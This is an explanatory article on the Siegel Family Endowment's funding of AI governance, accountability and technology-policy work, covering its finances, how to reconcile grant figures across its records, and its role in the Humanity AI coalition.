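# Siegel Family Endowment grants for AI governance research and civil society

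## The endowment and its reasons for funding work on AI

Siegel Family Endowment is a private foundation in New York, meaning a US charity that is funded mainly by one person, family or company and must publish a tax return every year. David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma, set it up in 2011 to study and influence how technology affects society. Most of its money goes to universities, education groups and local economic development. A smaller part funds work on AI governance (the laws, rules, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI), AI accountability (finding out what AI systems do to people and making those responsible answer for it), and AI's effects on jobs. This smaller part goes mostly to university centers, think tanks, labor groups and other civil society organizations, meaning groups outside both government and business.

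### Founder, staff and money

Siegel trained in AI before going into finance. He worked on a humanlike robotic hand at MIT and received his doctorate there in 1991, according to MIT News' *MIT welcomes David Siegel SM ’86, PhD ’91* (2026). In 2001 he co-founded Two Sigma, which uses machine learning to invest. He gave up day-to-day management of the firm in 2024, though he is still co-chair. Also in 2024, he founded Open Athena, a nonprofit that supplies university labs with AI engineers and computing power.

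He chairs the endowment without pay. Katy Knight, the president and executive director, joined in 2017 after jobs at Google and Two Sigma, according to the biographical page *Katy Knight*. John Irons heads research and Joshua Elder heads grantmaking. Knight signed the mid-year letter sent with the endowment's list of grants (Siegel Family Endowment, 2025). Elder signed the next letter (Siegel Family Endowment, 2026), but the undated staff page *Our Team* lists Knight in the top post.

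The foundation started with $5 million in 2011 and received another $43 million the next year. ProPublica's *Siegel Family Endowment Inc*, which collects the tax returns, shows only about $5.6 million in further contributions since then, though its extracted figures skip 2016 to 2018. Most of the rest of the foundation's money seems to have come from investment income. Assets grew from $369.1 million at the end of 2019 to $568.1 million at the end of 2024, while yearly expenses, which include salaries and other running costs as well as grants, rose from $22.3 million to $37.0 million. US law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year, so a growing endowment has to give more. *Siegel Family Endowment C/O LYUDMILA KOYENOVA*, from the filings database Impala, lists $27.8 million in grants in 2024, spread over about 160 grantees.

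### What the interest areas cover

The endowment sorts its main grants into three interest areas: Learning, Workforce (which it now calls Work) and Infrastructure. Learning is about schools and lifelong education. Workforce is largely about how employers use AI and what that does to the people they employ. Several further labels catch what falls outside the three, among them Chairman's Initiative. Added up by label, the grants that the endowment approved in the first half of 2025 look like this:

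| Label | Committed | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $13.85 million | Cornell Tech, $8.5 million |
| Workforce | $7.05 million | Center on Rural Innovation, $6 million |
| Learning | $2.41 million | Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, $1.5 million |
| Leadership | $2.39 million | Aspen Institute and Barack Obama Foundation, $1 million each |
| Chairman's Initiative | $1.69 million | Center for American Progress and FWD.us Education Fund, $500,000 each |
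| Ancillary | $1.57 million | Birmingham Promise, $500,000 |
| Effective Philanthropy | $0.95 million | National Council of Nonprofits, $400,000 |

Most of the AI policy grants carry the label "Infrastructure", which the endowment uses for digital, social and physical systems together. *The Siegel Times* (2025), the endowment's year-end review, gives the aim as rethinking how society defines, designs, governs and funds these systems, and AI policy falls under governing them. The label also covers much else, so the size of the Infrastructure portfolio is a poor guide to how much the endowment spends on AI policy. Cornell Tech and Stanford's design school received $12.7 million of the $13.85 million in the table, while the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab, the only clear technology-policy group under the label in that half-year, received $300,000 over two years.

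### The stated reasons

The endowment describes its role as "society's risk capital," by which it means funding work that could answer a timely question and later grow, before anyone knows whether it will.

Siegel Family Endowment's *Our Approach* describes grantmaking modeled on the scientific method. Staff pose a question, form a hypothesis, fund academic and field work that might produce evidence, interpret the results and start again with a better question. Until recently each grant had its own question. Now several grantees work on one shared question from different angles, each with a hypothesis about what its work will add. Grantmaking fits the scientific model less closely than this language suggests. The overarching question for Infrastructure, as Siegel Family Endowment has put it, is how to reframe infrastructure so that everyone can participate in, contribute to and thrive in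 a changing society. No result could settle that question, so it works better as a statement of values that helps staff choose between projects.

A second idea is "technopragmatism," which means starting from a problem and only then asking whether technology would help. "Often, the answer is no," the endowment writes in *You spoke, we listened*, an account of interviews with its grantees. It also says there that it gives no preference to proposals featuring new technology. It prefers what its staff call "unsexy" work, such as governance structures that ensure accountability. This is about as close as the general rationale comes to a specific reason for funding AI governance.

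The endowment also claims that ordinary people can shape technology. When Siegel Family Endowment (2026) announced $27.9 million in grants on November 30, it called technology "neither predetermined nor inevitable," and Elder argued that both our understanding of technological change and our ability to shape it lag behind the change itself. Knight had written in the 2025 letter that nobody has to accept the future that a dominant force is selling. Throughout, the endowment is concerned with who benefits from AI and who decides about it, rather than with catastrophic accidents or loss of control.

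The endowment's best evidence for this claim comes from small cases. Leanlab Education, a grantee, brings teachers in to help design classroom software, and its schools have produced more than 450 recommendations for companies. One company, LitLab, had planned a tool that generates reading texts for young children, and it added feedback on how well each child was reading after teachers asked for it. So users can change a small firm's product when someone arranges for them to meet with the firm. The governance grants depend on the much harder question of whether communities can change what the largest AI developers build, or what legislators require of those developers.

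In 2025 the endowment added an argument about research. Federal agencies were cutting research budgets, and Irons reported in the year-end review that "nearly all" of the endowment's research grantees had lost money for existing projects or expected fewer opportunities in future. Irons gave no count and didn't separate the grantees that had lost money from those that only expected fewer opportunities, so the statement shows that worry was widespread but not how much damage the cuts had done.

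The endowment responded by loosening its grant requirements, promising more money for research and arguing publicly for research funding in general. It also supports the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society. Irons argues that understanding is necessary but not sufficient for positive change. The endowment does not claim that private money can make up for the federal cuts, which the review puts in the billions, compared with foundation support in the millions.

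### David Siegel's views on AI

Siegel set out his own position in a July 2026 Fortune op-ed, *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (Siegel, 2026). He recalls that in the 1980s his office at MIT was next door to Richard Stallman's, the founder of the free software movement. Siegel thought software would advance only if companies kept their code to themselves. Stallman eventually persuaded him that code is a body of knowledge that grows stronger when people share it.

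Siegel argues that AI is software too, and that the most advanced systems are now closed. He warns that if science comes to rely on them, a few companies will control much of scientific progress. Doctors, engineers and judges will depend on answers they cannot check, because a model's explanation of itself is a plausible story made up afterwards and cannot replace an audit. He also thinks most "open" models are open in the less important way, because their makers release what a user needs to run the model but hold back the training data and the code that built it. He wants governments, companies and foundations to pay for an open alternative through public computing grants and support for universities and nonprofits. He also wants a rule that AI built with public money is open by default.

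Siegel addresses the objection that a published paper only describes a dangerous capability, whereas a released model is one. He accepts the difference but replies that we don't classify physics just because someone might misuse it, that closed models leak and get jailbroken anyway, and that what matters is whether open models add meaningful risk to what is already available. The physics comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the United States does classify nuclear weapons design. Added risk is the right test, but he offers no evidence of how much risk open models add.

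These views are very visible in the endowment's funding of science. The endowment promotes the op-ed on its own site, in *OpEd*, and its list of giving for the first half of 2026 includes two payments of $5 million each to Open Athena, which helps university labs build and release open scientific models. MIT, where Siegel is a life member of the governing corporation, received $4.1 million. Open Athena and MIT together received 40 percent of the $35.1 million on the list, which accounts for the whole increase over the $27.8 million granted in all of 2024. Knight praised Open Athena's work at some length in the 2025 review without mentioning that the endowment's chairman had founded it.

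Siegel's personal influence is hard to see in the governance grants. The policy groups on the same 2026 list, such as the University of Washington lab and the Federation of American Scientists, do not exist to promote open-source AI. Siegel's other recent writing does little to change this impression. TIME's *David Siegel* lists an article he co-wrote on the politics of data centers and a forthcoming book, *When Machines Act*.

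The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, received a 2025 grant under Chairman's Initiative and was due to receive $1 million in 2026. InfluenceWatch, a website that the conservative Capital Research Center runs to track the funding of advocacy groups, singles out an earlier $300,000 grant to this "left-of-center" organization. That description fits the think tank but would need qualifying if applied to the endowment's giving, since the grant was under 3 percent of the $11.4 million that InfluenceWatch counted for 2023, and the large sums go to universities, schools and rural development. The grantees with recognizable politics do lean left, though. The endowment also funds the Obama Foundation, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and the labor-backed Economic Policy Institute, and no prominent conservative policy group appears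 in its half-year lists for 2025 or 2026.

### How the endowment chooses grantees

Siegel Family Endowment accepts proposals by invitation only, according to its *What We Fund* and Impala's entry on the foundation. Staff look for groups whose work fits, get to know them and invite some to develop a proposal. The process takes about a year from first meeting to approval. The endowment's money can also reach organizations through occasional open competitions, such as the Learning Landscapes Challenge, whose two winners got $500,000 each, and through several pooled funds, in which funders combine their money and make grants jointly. Money must go to or through a US public charity. Ten of the grants awarded in 2025 went to first-time grantees.

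On average, a new grantee gets about $150,000 for one year. The endowment says its grants range from $100 to $3 million, but its own lists include larger 2025 commitments to Cornell Tech, the Center on Rural Innovation and Stanford's design school.

Unusually, the endowment's staff write grant proposals with the prospective grantee and present them at monthly board meetings. They also write the grant reports. This spares small organizations a lot of paperwork, but it means that published accounts of what a grant was for, or what it achieved, usually come from the people who recommended it.

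The grantees' views come mainly from nine confidential interviews that Rachel Burstein, an independent researcher, conducted for the endowment in 2025. Interviewees liked that the staff were willing to listen and let them change course. Their main complaint was that processes were unclear. Some had not known how a grant came about, what to submit and when, or whom to ask. "Nothing was straining," one said of the process, "but it was somewhat ambiguous." The sample is small. Because these organizations received grants and may want more, their criticism probably deserves more weight than their praise.

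The endowment accepted the complaint. It has added the page on what it funds, tells new partners to expect a twelve-month wait, and promises to tell applicants sooner when it won't fund them. It made the same promise the year before and admits it was slow to keep it. It also acknowledged a problem that clearer timelines won't solve. Its grants follow its own questions, so a project can teach everyone a great deal and still fall out of favor when those questions change.

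## How to find what a grant was worth

The endowment's grants appear in its tax return, the grantee list on its website, the shorter lists it publishes with its letters, and its press releases. The figures often differ, usually because some records show commitments and others show payments. A commitment is the full sum the endowment promises a grantee, often over several years, and a payment is the part it hands over in a given period.

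### The tax return

A private foundation's tax return, Form 990-PF, records payments. It is the most reliable of the four records because the foundation signs it under penalty of perjury, but it is also the least convenient. The endowment's 2022 return has a single entry, "See Attachment 15," in place of a list of grantees, and databases that read returns automatically treat this as one huge grant. GrantExec, for example, lists a median grant of $24.77 million. Impala shows 157 grantees sharing one grant of nearly $27.8 million for 2024. It also puts the largest share of the endowment's grants above $10 million, yet lists a median first-year grant of about $65,000.

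ProPublica shows $33.1 million in charitable disbursements for 2024, which is more than the $27.8 million in grants because it includes costs such as salaries. GrantExec labels its figures a year late. Comparing its asset figures with ProPublica's shows that its total for "2023" is for 2022.

In mid-2026 the latest return on ProPublica was for 2024. A foundation that takes an extension can file as late as mid-November of the following year, and databases take time to add new returns, so grants from 2025 are the hardest to check.

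For earlier years, the payee lists in the endowment's year-end letters are a good substitute for the missing attachment. *Reflections on 2021 from Katy Knight, Executive Director* (Knight, 2021) lists every payee for that year, and the total of $24,452,401 matches the tax return exactly. The list in *Hope in the Details* (Siegel Family Endowment, 2022) totals only $20,000 more than the return.

Siegel Family Endowment's final grant lists are easy to confuse with its interim ones. The interim list *2023 Giving To Date* (2023) stops at $11.4 million, the total InfluenceWatch used for 2023. The final list (Siegel Family Endowment, 2023) totals $26.9 million. The $300,000 grant to the Center for American Progress that InfluenceWatch singled out was therefore about 1 percent of the year's giving, rather than almost 3 percent.

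### The grantee list

Siegel Family Endowment's *Our Grantees* is the easiest place to look up a single organization. Each entry lists the grantee's name, the interest area, the full amount committed and the term, but not the grant's purpose or the amount paid so far. According to its footer, the list covers giving through 2024, but by August 2025 it also included grants from the first half of 2025.

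Searching by label is risky because a grantee's label can change from one grant to the next. The research institute Data & Society has a $600,000 grant for 2022–2024 under Infrastructure and another $600,000 for 2024–2026 under Workforce.

Inconsistent grantee names are a bigger problem. The list has a $500,000 grant to the Day One Project, a science policy program, but the matching payment in 2021 went to the Federation of American Scientists, which runs it. The interim list for 2023 has $75,000 for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, which studies technology's effects on society. In the later lists, this seems to have become $75,000 for Cornell Tech, a different part of the university. The City University of New York appears twice with the same $2.25 million, once under its initials and once under its research foundation, and both terms start in 2017. These are probably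 one grant, so adding up the column would give too high a total.

### Half-year lists and press releases

Siegel Family Endowment's grant lists for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable, though they look similar. The 2025 list shows newly approved grants at their full value, $29.9 million in total. The endowment also states there that it had "executed" $19.2 million by June 30. It doesn't define "executed," which most likely means "paid." If it paid each new grant in equal yearly installments, the first installments would total only about $14 million, so the $19.2 million probably includes payments on older grants.

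The 2026 list gives only payees and amounts, with an asterisk on payments scheduled by August 31. Twelve of the amounts are exactly half or a third of a commitment made the year before. The Center on Rural Innovation, for example, is listed at $2 million in 2026, a third of its $6 million commitment in 2025. The 2025 list totals $29.9 million in commitments and the 2026 list totals $35.1 million in payments, so comparing them doesn't show whether giving grew.

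Press releases usually give the total and the recipients' names but not the individual amounts. They are mainly useful for learning what a grant is for. For instance, only the July 2025 release explains that the $300,000 for Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy pays for research on how AI affects people in business operations jobs.

In that release, Siegel Family Endowment (2025) announced nearly $17 million in grants. The twelve grantees it describes had commitments totaling $15.6 million, and adding Cornell Tech's $8.5 million would bring the total to $24.1 million. The release therefore seems to count only some of the half-year's grants, at full value, and to leave out the largest.

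The December 2025 release from Siegel Family Endowment (2025) has $15.4 million in its headline and $15.6 million in its text, with no explanation for the small difference. More importantly, the July and December releases total less than $33 million, while Siegel Family Endowment put its commitments for all of 2025 at $44 million, so about a quarter of the year's commitments are in neither release.

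For 2026 the gap is wider. Siegel Family Endowment (2026) announced $14 million in May. Sixteen of the twenty organizations named in the release are also on the endowment's half-year list, where their payments add up to $13.2 million. Of this, $10 million went to Open Athena, David Siegel's nonprofit. If the $14 million includes both of Open Athena's payments, as seems likely from the totals, then most of it was for scientific AI, although the release was mostly about education. Most of the rest of the $35.1 million on the list is a $4 million payment to MIT and installments on older grants.

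The $27.9 million that Siegel Family Endowment announced in November 2026 can't simply be added to the $35.1 million, because some of the same money may well be in both totals. The November release lists the Advanced Education Research and Development Fund, Bellwether and the Biodesign Challenge, and all three already have payments on the first-half list, due by the end of August.

### One grantee across the records

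These differences can mislead readers about the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's funding. The grantee list has $125,000 for the "University of Washington" in 2023–2024 and $300,000 for the lab in 2025–2027, and the 2026 list has another $150,000 for the lab. The $150,000 is almost certainly an installment of the $300,000 grant, because it is exactly half that amount and falls within the grant's two-year term. Adding all three figures to get $575,000 would therefore count the $150,000 twice.

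The correct total for the university is $425,000, of which $300,000 is definitely for the lab. The earlier $125,000 probably went to the lab too, because it has the same Infrastructure label as the lab's grant. But no purpose appears next to it, and the university has many other departments that study technology.

### Grants that pass through a fiscal sponsor

Some grants go to a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for a project that is not itself a charity. The sponsor's name may be the only one on the list, even though the project does the work.

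The largest case is New Venture Fund, a Washington charity that sponsors many projects. The grantee list shows eight grants to the fund between 2020 and 2025, totaling $8.5 million and labeled only "Infrastructure." That is more than the endowment has committed to most of the policy groups it funds by name.

The year-end lists contain most of the information needed to work out what a grant was worth. Knight's 2021 list shows a $1.6 million payment to New Venture Fund, with three purposes in brackets: the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund, the Public Interest Technology University Network, and Giving Compass, a service for donors. The grantee list shows a separate $100,000 grant to Giving Compass for that year, which leaves $1.5 million for the other two. This equals all of a $1 million grant for 2021–2022 plus half of another $1 million grant for 2021–2023.

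The same method accounts for everything the endowment paid New Venture Fund in 2022 and 2023. Four of the eight grants, worth $4.75 million, match the payments exactly. The interim list for 2023 also names the university network as the recipient of $750,000 that the final list puts under New Venture Fund. For 2024, Siegel Family Endowment (2024) described a grant to the network for career fairs and fellowships at its regional hubs. One of the three New Venture Fund grants from that year is again for $750,000. The two technology programs therefore almost certainly received most of the $8.5 million, but the endowment has not published the split between them. The purpose of the first $1 million, from 2020, is a guess based on the later grants.

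Public interest technology means designing, studying and regulating technology for public benefit, and training people to do so. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Allied Work*, the Infrastructure Fund is a pooled fund whose current and past members include the Ford Foundation and Schmidt Futures. The university network supports teaching and applied projects at its members.

Other funders' records show more clearly what New Venture Fund does with such grants. Ford Foundation's *New Venture Fund* lists $4.25 million for the university network to pass on to others for curricula, research agendas and practical training. A second Ford entry of the same title lists $1.5 million for running the Infrastructure Fund. Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* lists another $1 million for the network. Each entry gives the grant's purpose in a line or two, and the endowment could easily do the same.

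Most of this money pays for training people and building up an academic field. Some of it may have reached work on AI policy, but other people chose the final recipients, and the endowment's lists show only the grant to New Venture Fund, not where the money went next. Counting the $8.5 million as funding for AI governance would be a mistake.

The name of a sponsored project can also be misleading. The "Foundation for Civic AI," listed as a grantee at $250,000, sounds like a policy group. It seems to be the project that the December 2024 release calls the Foundation for Civic Knowledge, sponsored by a charity named Res Publica. That project was meant to give nonprofits access to GPUs, the expensive chips that run AI.

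### How much of the 2026 giving went to AI governance?

Since the 2026 list has no purposes or labels, any estimate depends on sorting the payees. One workable rule is to include every organization that plausibly works on AI policy or on AI and jobs, and to count its whole payment. Eight payees qualify:

| Payee | Payment |
|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | $1,000,000 |
| RAISE US | $1,000,000 |
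| Aspen Institute | $500,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | $250,000 |
| New America | $200,000 |
| Harvard Law Center for Labor and a Just Economy | $150,000 |
| University of Washington Tech Policy Lab | $150,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,260,000** |

This is 9 percent of the $35.1 million. It is probably too high, because several of these organizations work on many subjects and their payments may have little to do with AI. The Aspen Institute's $500,000 is half of a $1 million commitment labeled "Leadership," and the July 2025 release describes Aspen's work as bringing people together to discuss how new technologies affect the spread of information. The rule could also miss relevant grants, since universities such as Stanford and Princeton received money for unstated purposes.

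A stricter rule would include only the Harvard center and the Washington lab, where a release or the recipient's name links the money to the subject. They received $300,000, or just under 1 percent. A looser rule would add groups that prepare people for an economy with more AI: the Center on Rural Innovation, the training program Pursuit, and Opportunity AI, a network of funders. That would bring the total to $6.4 million, or 18 percent.

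Whether to count Open Athena affects the share most. Adding its $10 million to the original eight payees raises the share from 9 to 38 percent, and adding MIT's $4.1 million as well raises it to 49 percent. Open Athena's money pays for engineering. In 2025 it helped labs build models for genomics, climate and materials science, which is different from writing rules for AI or investigating its harms. The case for including it is that, on Siegel's argument for openness, its models could make AI more accountable. If Open Athena's two payments are instead left out of the total, on the grounds that they are large enough to distort it, the eight payees' share is 13 percent.

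MIT belongs outside AI governance for a similar reason. The endowment's $15 million commitment to the university for 2018–2024 is labeled "Learning," but the interim list for 2023 has a $1 million payment to MIT Quest, which studies how human thinking can inform AI and what AI can reveal about human thinking. No other MIT grant running that year was large enough to cover this payment, so it appears to be part of the $15 million. The $4 million payment in 2026 has no stated purpose, but it probably supports the same research, since Siegel Family Endowment's *Our 2025 Year in Review* (2025) links to a post about "a continued commitment to understanding intelligence" at MIT.

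## Grants for AI policy, accountability and civil society

Since 2019 the endowment has committed about $20.5 million to ten organizations that study technology policy, argue for particular policies or train people to work on them. Very little of this money is specifically for AI. Two-thirds of the total goes to Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, for public interest technology in general. The sums and terms below come from Siegel Family Endowment's grantee list.

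| Grantee | Commitments | Total | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell Tech | $5.1 million (2021–2025), $8.5 million (2025–2030) | $13.6 million | Public interest technology |
| Data & Society | $600,000 each (2019–2021, 2022–2024, 2024–2026) | $1.8 million | Technology and society; AI and work in the latest grant |
| NYU Center for Social Media and Politics | $450,000 (2019–2022), $500,000 (2022–2024), $500,000 (2024–2026) | $1.45 million | Social media |
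| Aspen Digital | $300,000 (2024–2026), $1 million (2025–2027) | $1.3 million | Technology and public information |
| TechCongress | $350,000 (2022–2023), $250,000 (2023–2024), $250,000 (2024–2025) | $850,000 | Technologists in Congress |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | $150,000 (2023–2024), $500,000 (2024–2026) | $650,000 | Technology policy |
| All Tech Is Human | $300,000 (2024–2026) | $300,000 | Careers in public interest technology |
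| Foundation for Civic AI | $250,000 (2024–2025) | $250,000 | AI computing for nonprofits |
| Responsible Innovation Labs | $150,000 (2024–2025) | $150,000 | Responsible AI in startups |
| MIT AI Policy Forum | $100,000 (2021–2022) | $100,000 | AI policy |
| **Total** | | **$20.45 million** | |

Four of these grants, the last three in the table and Data & Society's latest, are about AI, judging by their stated purpose or the recipient's work. They add up to $1.1 million, which is 5 percent of the total, or 16 percent without Cornell Tech. The other groups also work on AI with money meant for technology in general, but the endowment's records don't show how much of it goes to AI. The endowment's announcements describe what grantees do but don't name a report, tool or law that came out of a grant, so the results are much harder to establish than the amounts.

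### Policy and advocacy

The Center for Democracy & Technology is a Washington nonprofit that defends civil liberties in technology law. Siegel Family Endowment gave it $150,000 for one year and then $500,000 over two years, raising the yearly amount by two-thirds. The endowment announced the larger grant in December 2024. It grouped the center with organizations that help communities control their digital lives and make online spaces more trustworthy, and did not connect the grant to AI.

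About a year later, when Siegel Family Endowment joined Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, it cited its support for the center as an example of existing grantmaking that matched the coalition's aims. The center works on both subjects, so both descriptions fit. But anyone who sorts the grants by the endowment's descriptions will get different results depending on which announcement they use.

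Aspen Digital is an Aspen Institute program that brings together people from government, industry and civil society to discuss technology. The grantee list has seven grants to the institute, totaling $2.4 million, but doesn't specify the program for any of them. The $300,000 grant for 2024–2026 is almost certainly for Aspen Digital, because the December 2024 release names the program. The $1 million grant probably is too, because Siegel Family Endowment named Aspen Digital in its July 2025 release and approved only one Aspen grant in that half-year.

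Part of the $1 million may have gone to a different Aspen program, the Alliance for Social Trust, which Katy Knight also praised in Siegel Family Endowment's *The Practice of Uncertainty* (2025). The same letter has the clearest example of AI work involving Aspen Digital. Endowment staff worked with Aspen Digital and the Thomson Reuters Foundation in Europe to examine how AI is affecting civic debate and social trust. Knight named no publication or decision that followed.

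### Research on technology and society

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, has received three two-year grants of $600,000 each. Inflation has reduced what that amount can buy since 2019. The latest grant is for research on policies for AI at work and workers' rights over their data. The institute's largest AI project connected with the endowment is AI Civics, but Humanity AI funds it.

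NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics has received almost as much, for work that Siegel Family Endowment describes as examining how information flows in the social media era. AI is part of that subject, since algorithms determine what people see on social media, but a grant to study political information online is not an AI governance grant. The grantee list also shows $260,000 for "New York University" in 2023–2024. This probably went to Rebuild by Design, a planning group at the university that received the same amount the year before, so the center's total excludes it.

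Some larger grants on the list may also have paid for technology policy research, but the evidence is too uncertain to include them in the table. Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society received two Infrastructure grants worth $6.05 million between 2019 and 2024, and the Mozilla Foundation received two worth $1 million. Princeton has received $2.4 million since 2020, all under Chairman's Initiative. The endowment's 2025 review mentions past support for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which studies how digital technology affects privacy, security, jobs and the media, but it's unclear which of the Princeton grants, if any, provided that support.

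### People for government and public interest technology

TechCongress places engineers and computer scientists in policymaking jobs in the US Congress, through one program for fellows and another for scholars. The endowment's $850,000 over three years was a large grant for an organization of this kind. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two general support grants of $450,000, one lasting three years and the other 40 months. That is about $150,000 a year, compared with $250,000 or more from the endowment. The congressional offices decide how to use the technical knowledge of the people TechCongress places, who might help write an AI bill or spend the year on broadband.

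All Tech Is Human builds networks of people who want to work on responsible technology. The endowment funds it, along with Govern for America and the Black Tech Futures Research Institute, to help create routes into public interest jobs. All Tech Is Human has received one grant, for $300,000.

The Cornell Tech grants fund an initiative called Public Interest Tech, or PiTech. Copman's *$1M gift launches Cornell Tech’s Public Interest Tech* describes its aim as developing tools, datasets, research and teaching for public problems that might not attract federal research funding or commercial investment. The Atlantic Philanthropies, another foundation, gave $1 million to start it, and the endowment has since become a far larger funder. Siegel Family Endowment's *Adaptability and Pragmatism* lists a $1 million payment to PiTech in 2024. That payment must have come from the $5.1 million commitment,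 because no other commitment running that year was both large enough and under the same label. Knight's 2025 letter connects the initiative with the $8.5 million that followed.

Counting all this as AI funding would be a mistake. At an event that Siegel Family Endowment described on its site, Deborah Estrin, an associate dean at Cornell Tech, said public interest technology "needs to be as broad in scope as tech itself has become." But if even a tenth of the $13.6 million paid for work on AI, that would be more than the four AI grants in the table combined.

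### The three smallest grants

The Foundation for Civic AI's GPU project helps nonprofits use AI and has little to do with governing it. Res Publica, its apparent sponsor, is listed as receiving another $250,000 for 2023–2024 under Learning, though that grant may be unrelated to the GPU project.

The endowment gave $150,000 to Responsible Innovation Labs, which encourages startups and their investors to adopt responsible practices. It named the group in the December 2024 release but did not explain the grant. The MIT AI Policy Forum, which brings researchers and policymakers together, received $100,000. That grant is labeled "Chairman's Initiative", as are many of David Siegel's smaller gifts to universities. All three grants were for one year, and none of the recipients has a later grant on the grantee list.

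Siegel Family Endowment's *An Opening for Care* (2026), which lists giving for the first half of 2026, shows a matching payment for only one grant in the table, the $1 million to the Aspen Institute. None of the ten is among the organizations that Siegel Family Endowment (2026) named when it announced $14 million in May. This doesn't mean that the endowment has dropped them, since it could easily have finished paying a two-year grant from late 2024 by the end of 2025. Cornell Tech's absence is harder to explain, because its grant runs to 2030 and it had received its 2024 payment by the middle of that year. The endowment may have paid more at the start this time, or moved the payment date.

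### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is the largest AI effort the endowment has joined. Ten foundations launched it on October 14, 2025, the date on Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. They jointly promised $500 million over five years to give the public more say over AI, so the endowment's own part is easy to overstate. Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation co-chair the effort. The other members are the endowment and the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations.

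MacArthur Foundation said at the launch that each partner makes "aligned" grants from its own budget in one or more of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Partners also support a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages as fiscal sponsor and which began making grants in 2026. The $500 million seems to cover both the aligned grants and the pooled fund, but MacArthur gave no split between them. MacArthur announced its own first aligned grants, which are separate from the pooled fund, in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

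Siegel Family Endowment took a seat on the advisory board and committed $1 million, a publicly disclosed amount equal to 0.2 percent of the $500 million headline figure. An equal one-tenth share would have been $50 million, more than the endowment committed to all its grantees in 2025.

The endowment's aligned grants are in addition to the $1 million. It said it had recently given more than $10 million in total to organizations such as the Public Interest Technology University Network, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Aspen Digital and Quill, which makes AI tools for teaching writing. Grants to the organizations it named reach that total only if they include the New Venture Fund grants, which mostly paid for training. The $10 million is therefore a poor measure of the endowment's spending on AI, and adding it to the grants in the table would count some of them twice.

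#### The first grants

On May 12, 2026, Humanity AI announced grants to shape AI for the public good, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Of this money, $10 million was for a later open call and did not yet have recipients. The remaining $8 million consisted of ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million.

Several of the ten grants go to groups that investigate or criticize the AI industry. The AI Now Institute will do policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government. The Distributed AI Research Institute connects researchers who work with the communities that AI affects. TechEquity presses technology companies to answer for their economic effects, and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice works on accountability and repair for digital harms. Partnership on AI takes a more cooperative approach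 and includes industry among the parties it brings together.

The other grants are only loosely or partly related to AI accountability. The Center for Democracy & Technology's grant funds civil rights advocacy with legislators and regulators, and the Council on Foreign Relations will produce policy analysis. The Pulitzer Center trains journalists to report on AI. Student Defense is writing guidance on AI for colleges, especially those with little money, and Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past.

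The $3 million grant is for AI Civics, which Data & Society leads. The project explores how communities can have a voice in the way people create, deploy and use AI. The first phase will bring people together in libraries around the country, in partnership with the Digital Public Library of America. The grant is larger than everything else the endowment has committed to Data & Society since 2019.

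Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* says "these aren't grants for thought pieces" and calls them investments in groups that are shifting the balance of power. That description fits TechEquity better than the Council on Foreign Relations, whose grant is explicitly for ideas, analysis and public discussion. These are reasonable things to fund, but they don't by themselves give the public any power over an AI company.

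#### What counts as the endowment's money

None of these grants should count toward the endowment's total. The endowment put in $1 million, other foundations put in the rest, and the fund makes the grants. Crediting the endowment with the whole $18 million would overstate its contribution eighteenfold. Even if its entire $1 million had gone to the ten smaller grants, it could have paid for only two of them. Dividing the grants in proportion to each partner's contribution would be fairer, but that requires knowing how much the other nine put in.

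The Humanity AI fund supports a different kind of organization than the endowment does directly. Eight of the fund's ten recipients of $500,000, including AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Partnership on AI, are on neither the endowment's grantee list nor its list of payments for the first half of 2026. The endowment's own grants have gone mainly to universities, research institutes and training programs. It is connected to groups that campaign for AI accountability mostly through Humanity AI, to which it is a small contributor.

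Three organizations have money from both sources:

| Grantee | From the endowment | From Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | $1.8 million since 2019 | $3 million |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | $650,000 since 2023 | $500,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $10,000 in 2026 | $500,000 |

Siegel Family Endowment's $1 million for Humanity AI is hard to trace. The endowment named the coalition as a grantee in December 2025, but the endowment's payments for the first half of 2026 include none to the coalition or its fiscal sponsor, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The grant may appear under the sponsor's name in the endowment's tax return.

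#### The open call

Humanity AI (2026) opened applications for the remaining $10 million on September 10, with a deadline of October 21. US nonprofits could apply with community-led projects, including projects to influence how AI is governed, build AI on a community's own terms or challenge AI that serves it badly. Humanity AI particularly wanted applicants who had never seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI.

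The call covers education, labor and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. It leaves out democracy and security, two of the five areas from the launch, so a group working on policing or election rules would have to apply under another area. Among projects that depend on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to those that use open ones. David Siegel has argued for a similar preference, but nothing suggests that this one came from him, and the Mozilla Foundation, another partner, has long supported open software.

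### The partnership with the National Science Foundation

In 2024 the endowment also helped the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, start a research program called Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT). The program funded teams from different disciplines and sectors to work out how to address ethical, legal and social concerns from the start of a technology's development. NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* lists the endowment as a philanthropic partner, along with the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Pivotal Ventures and the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation.

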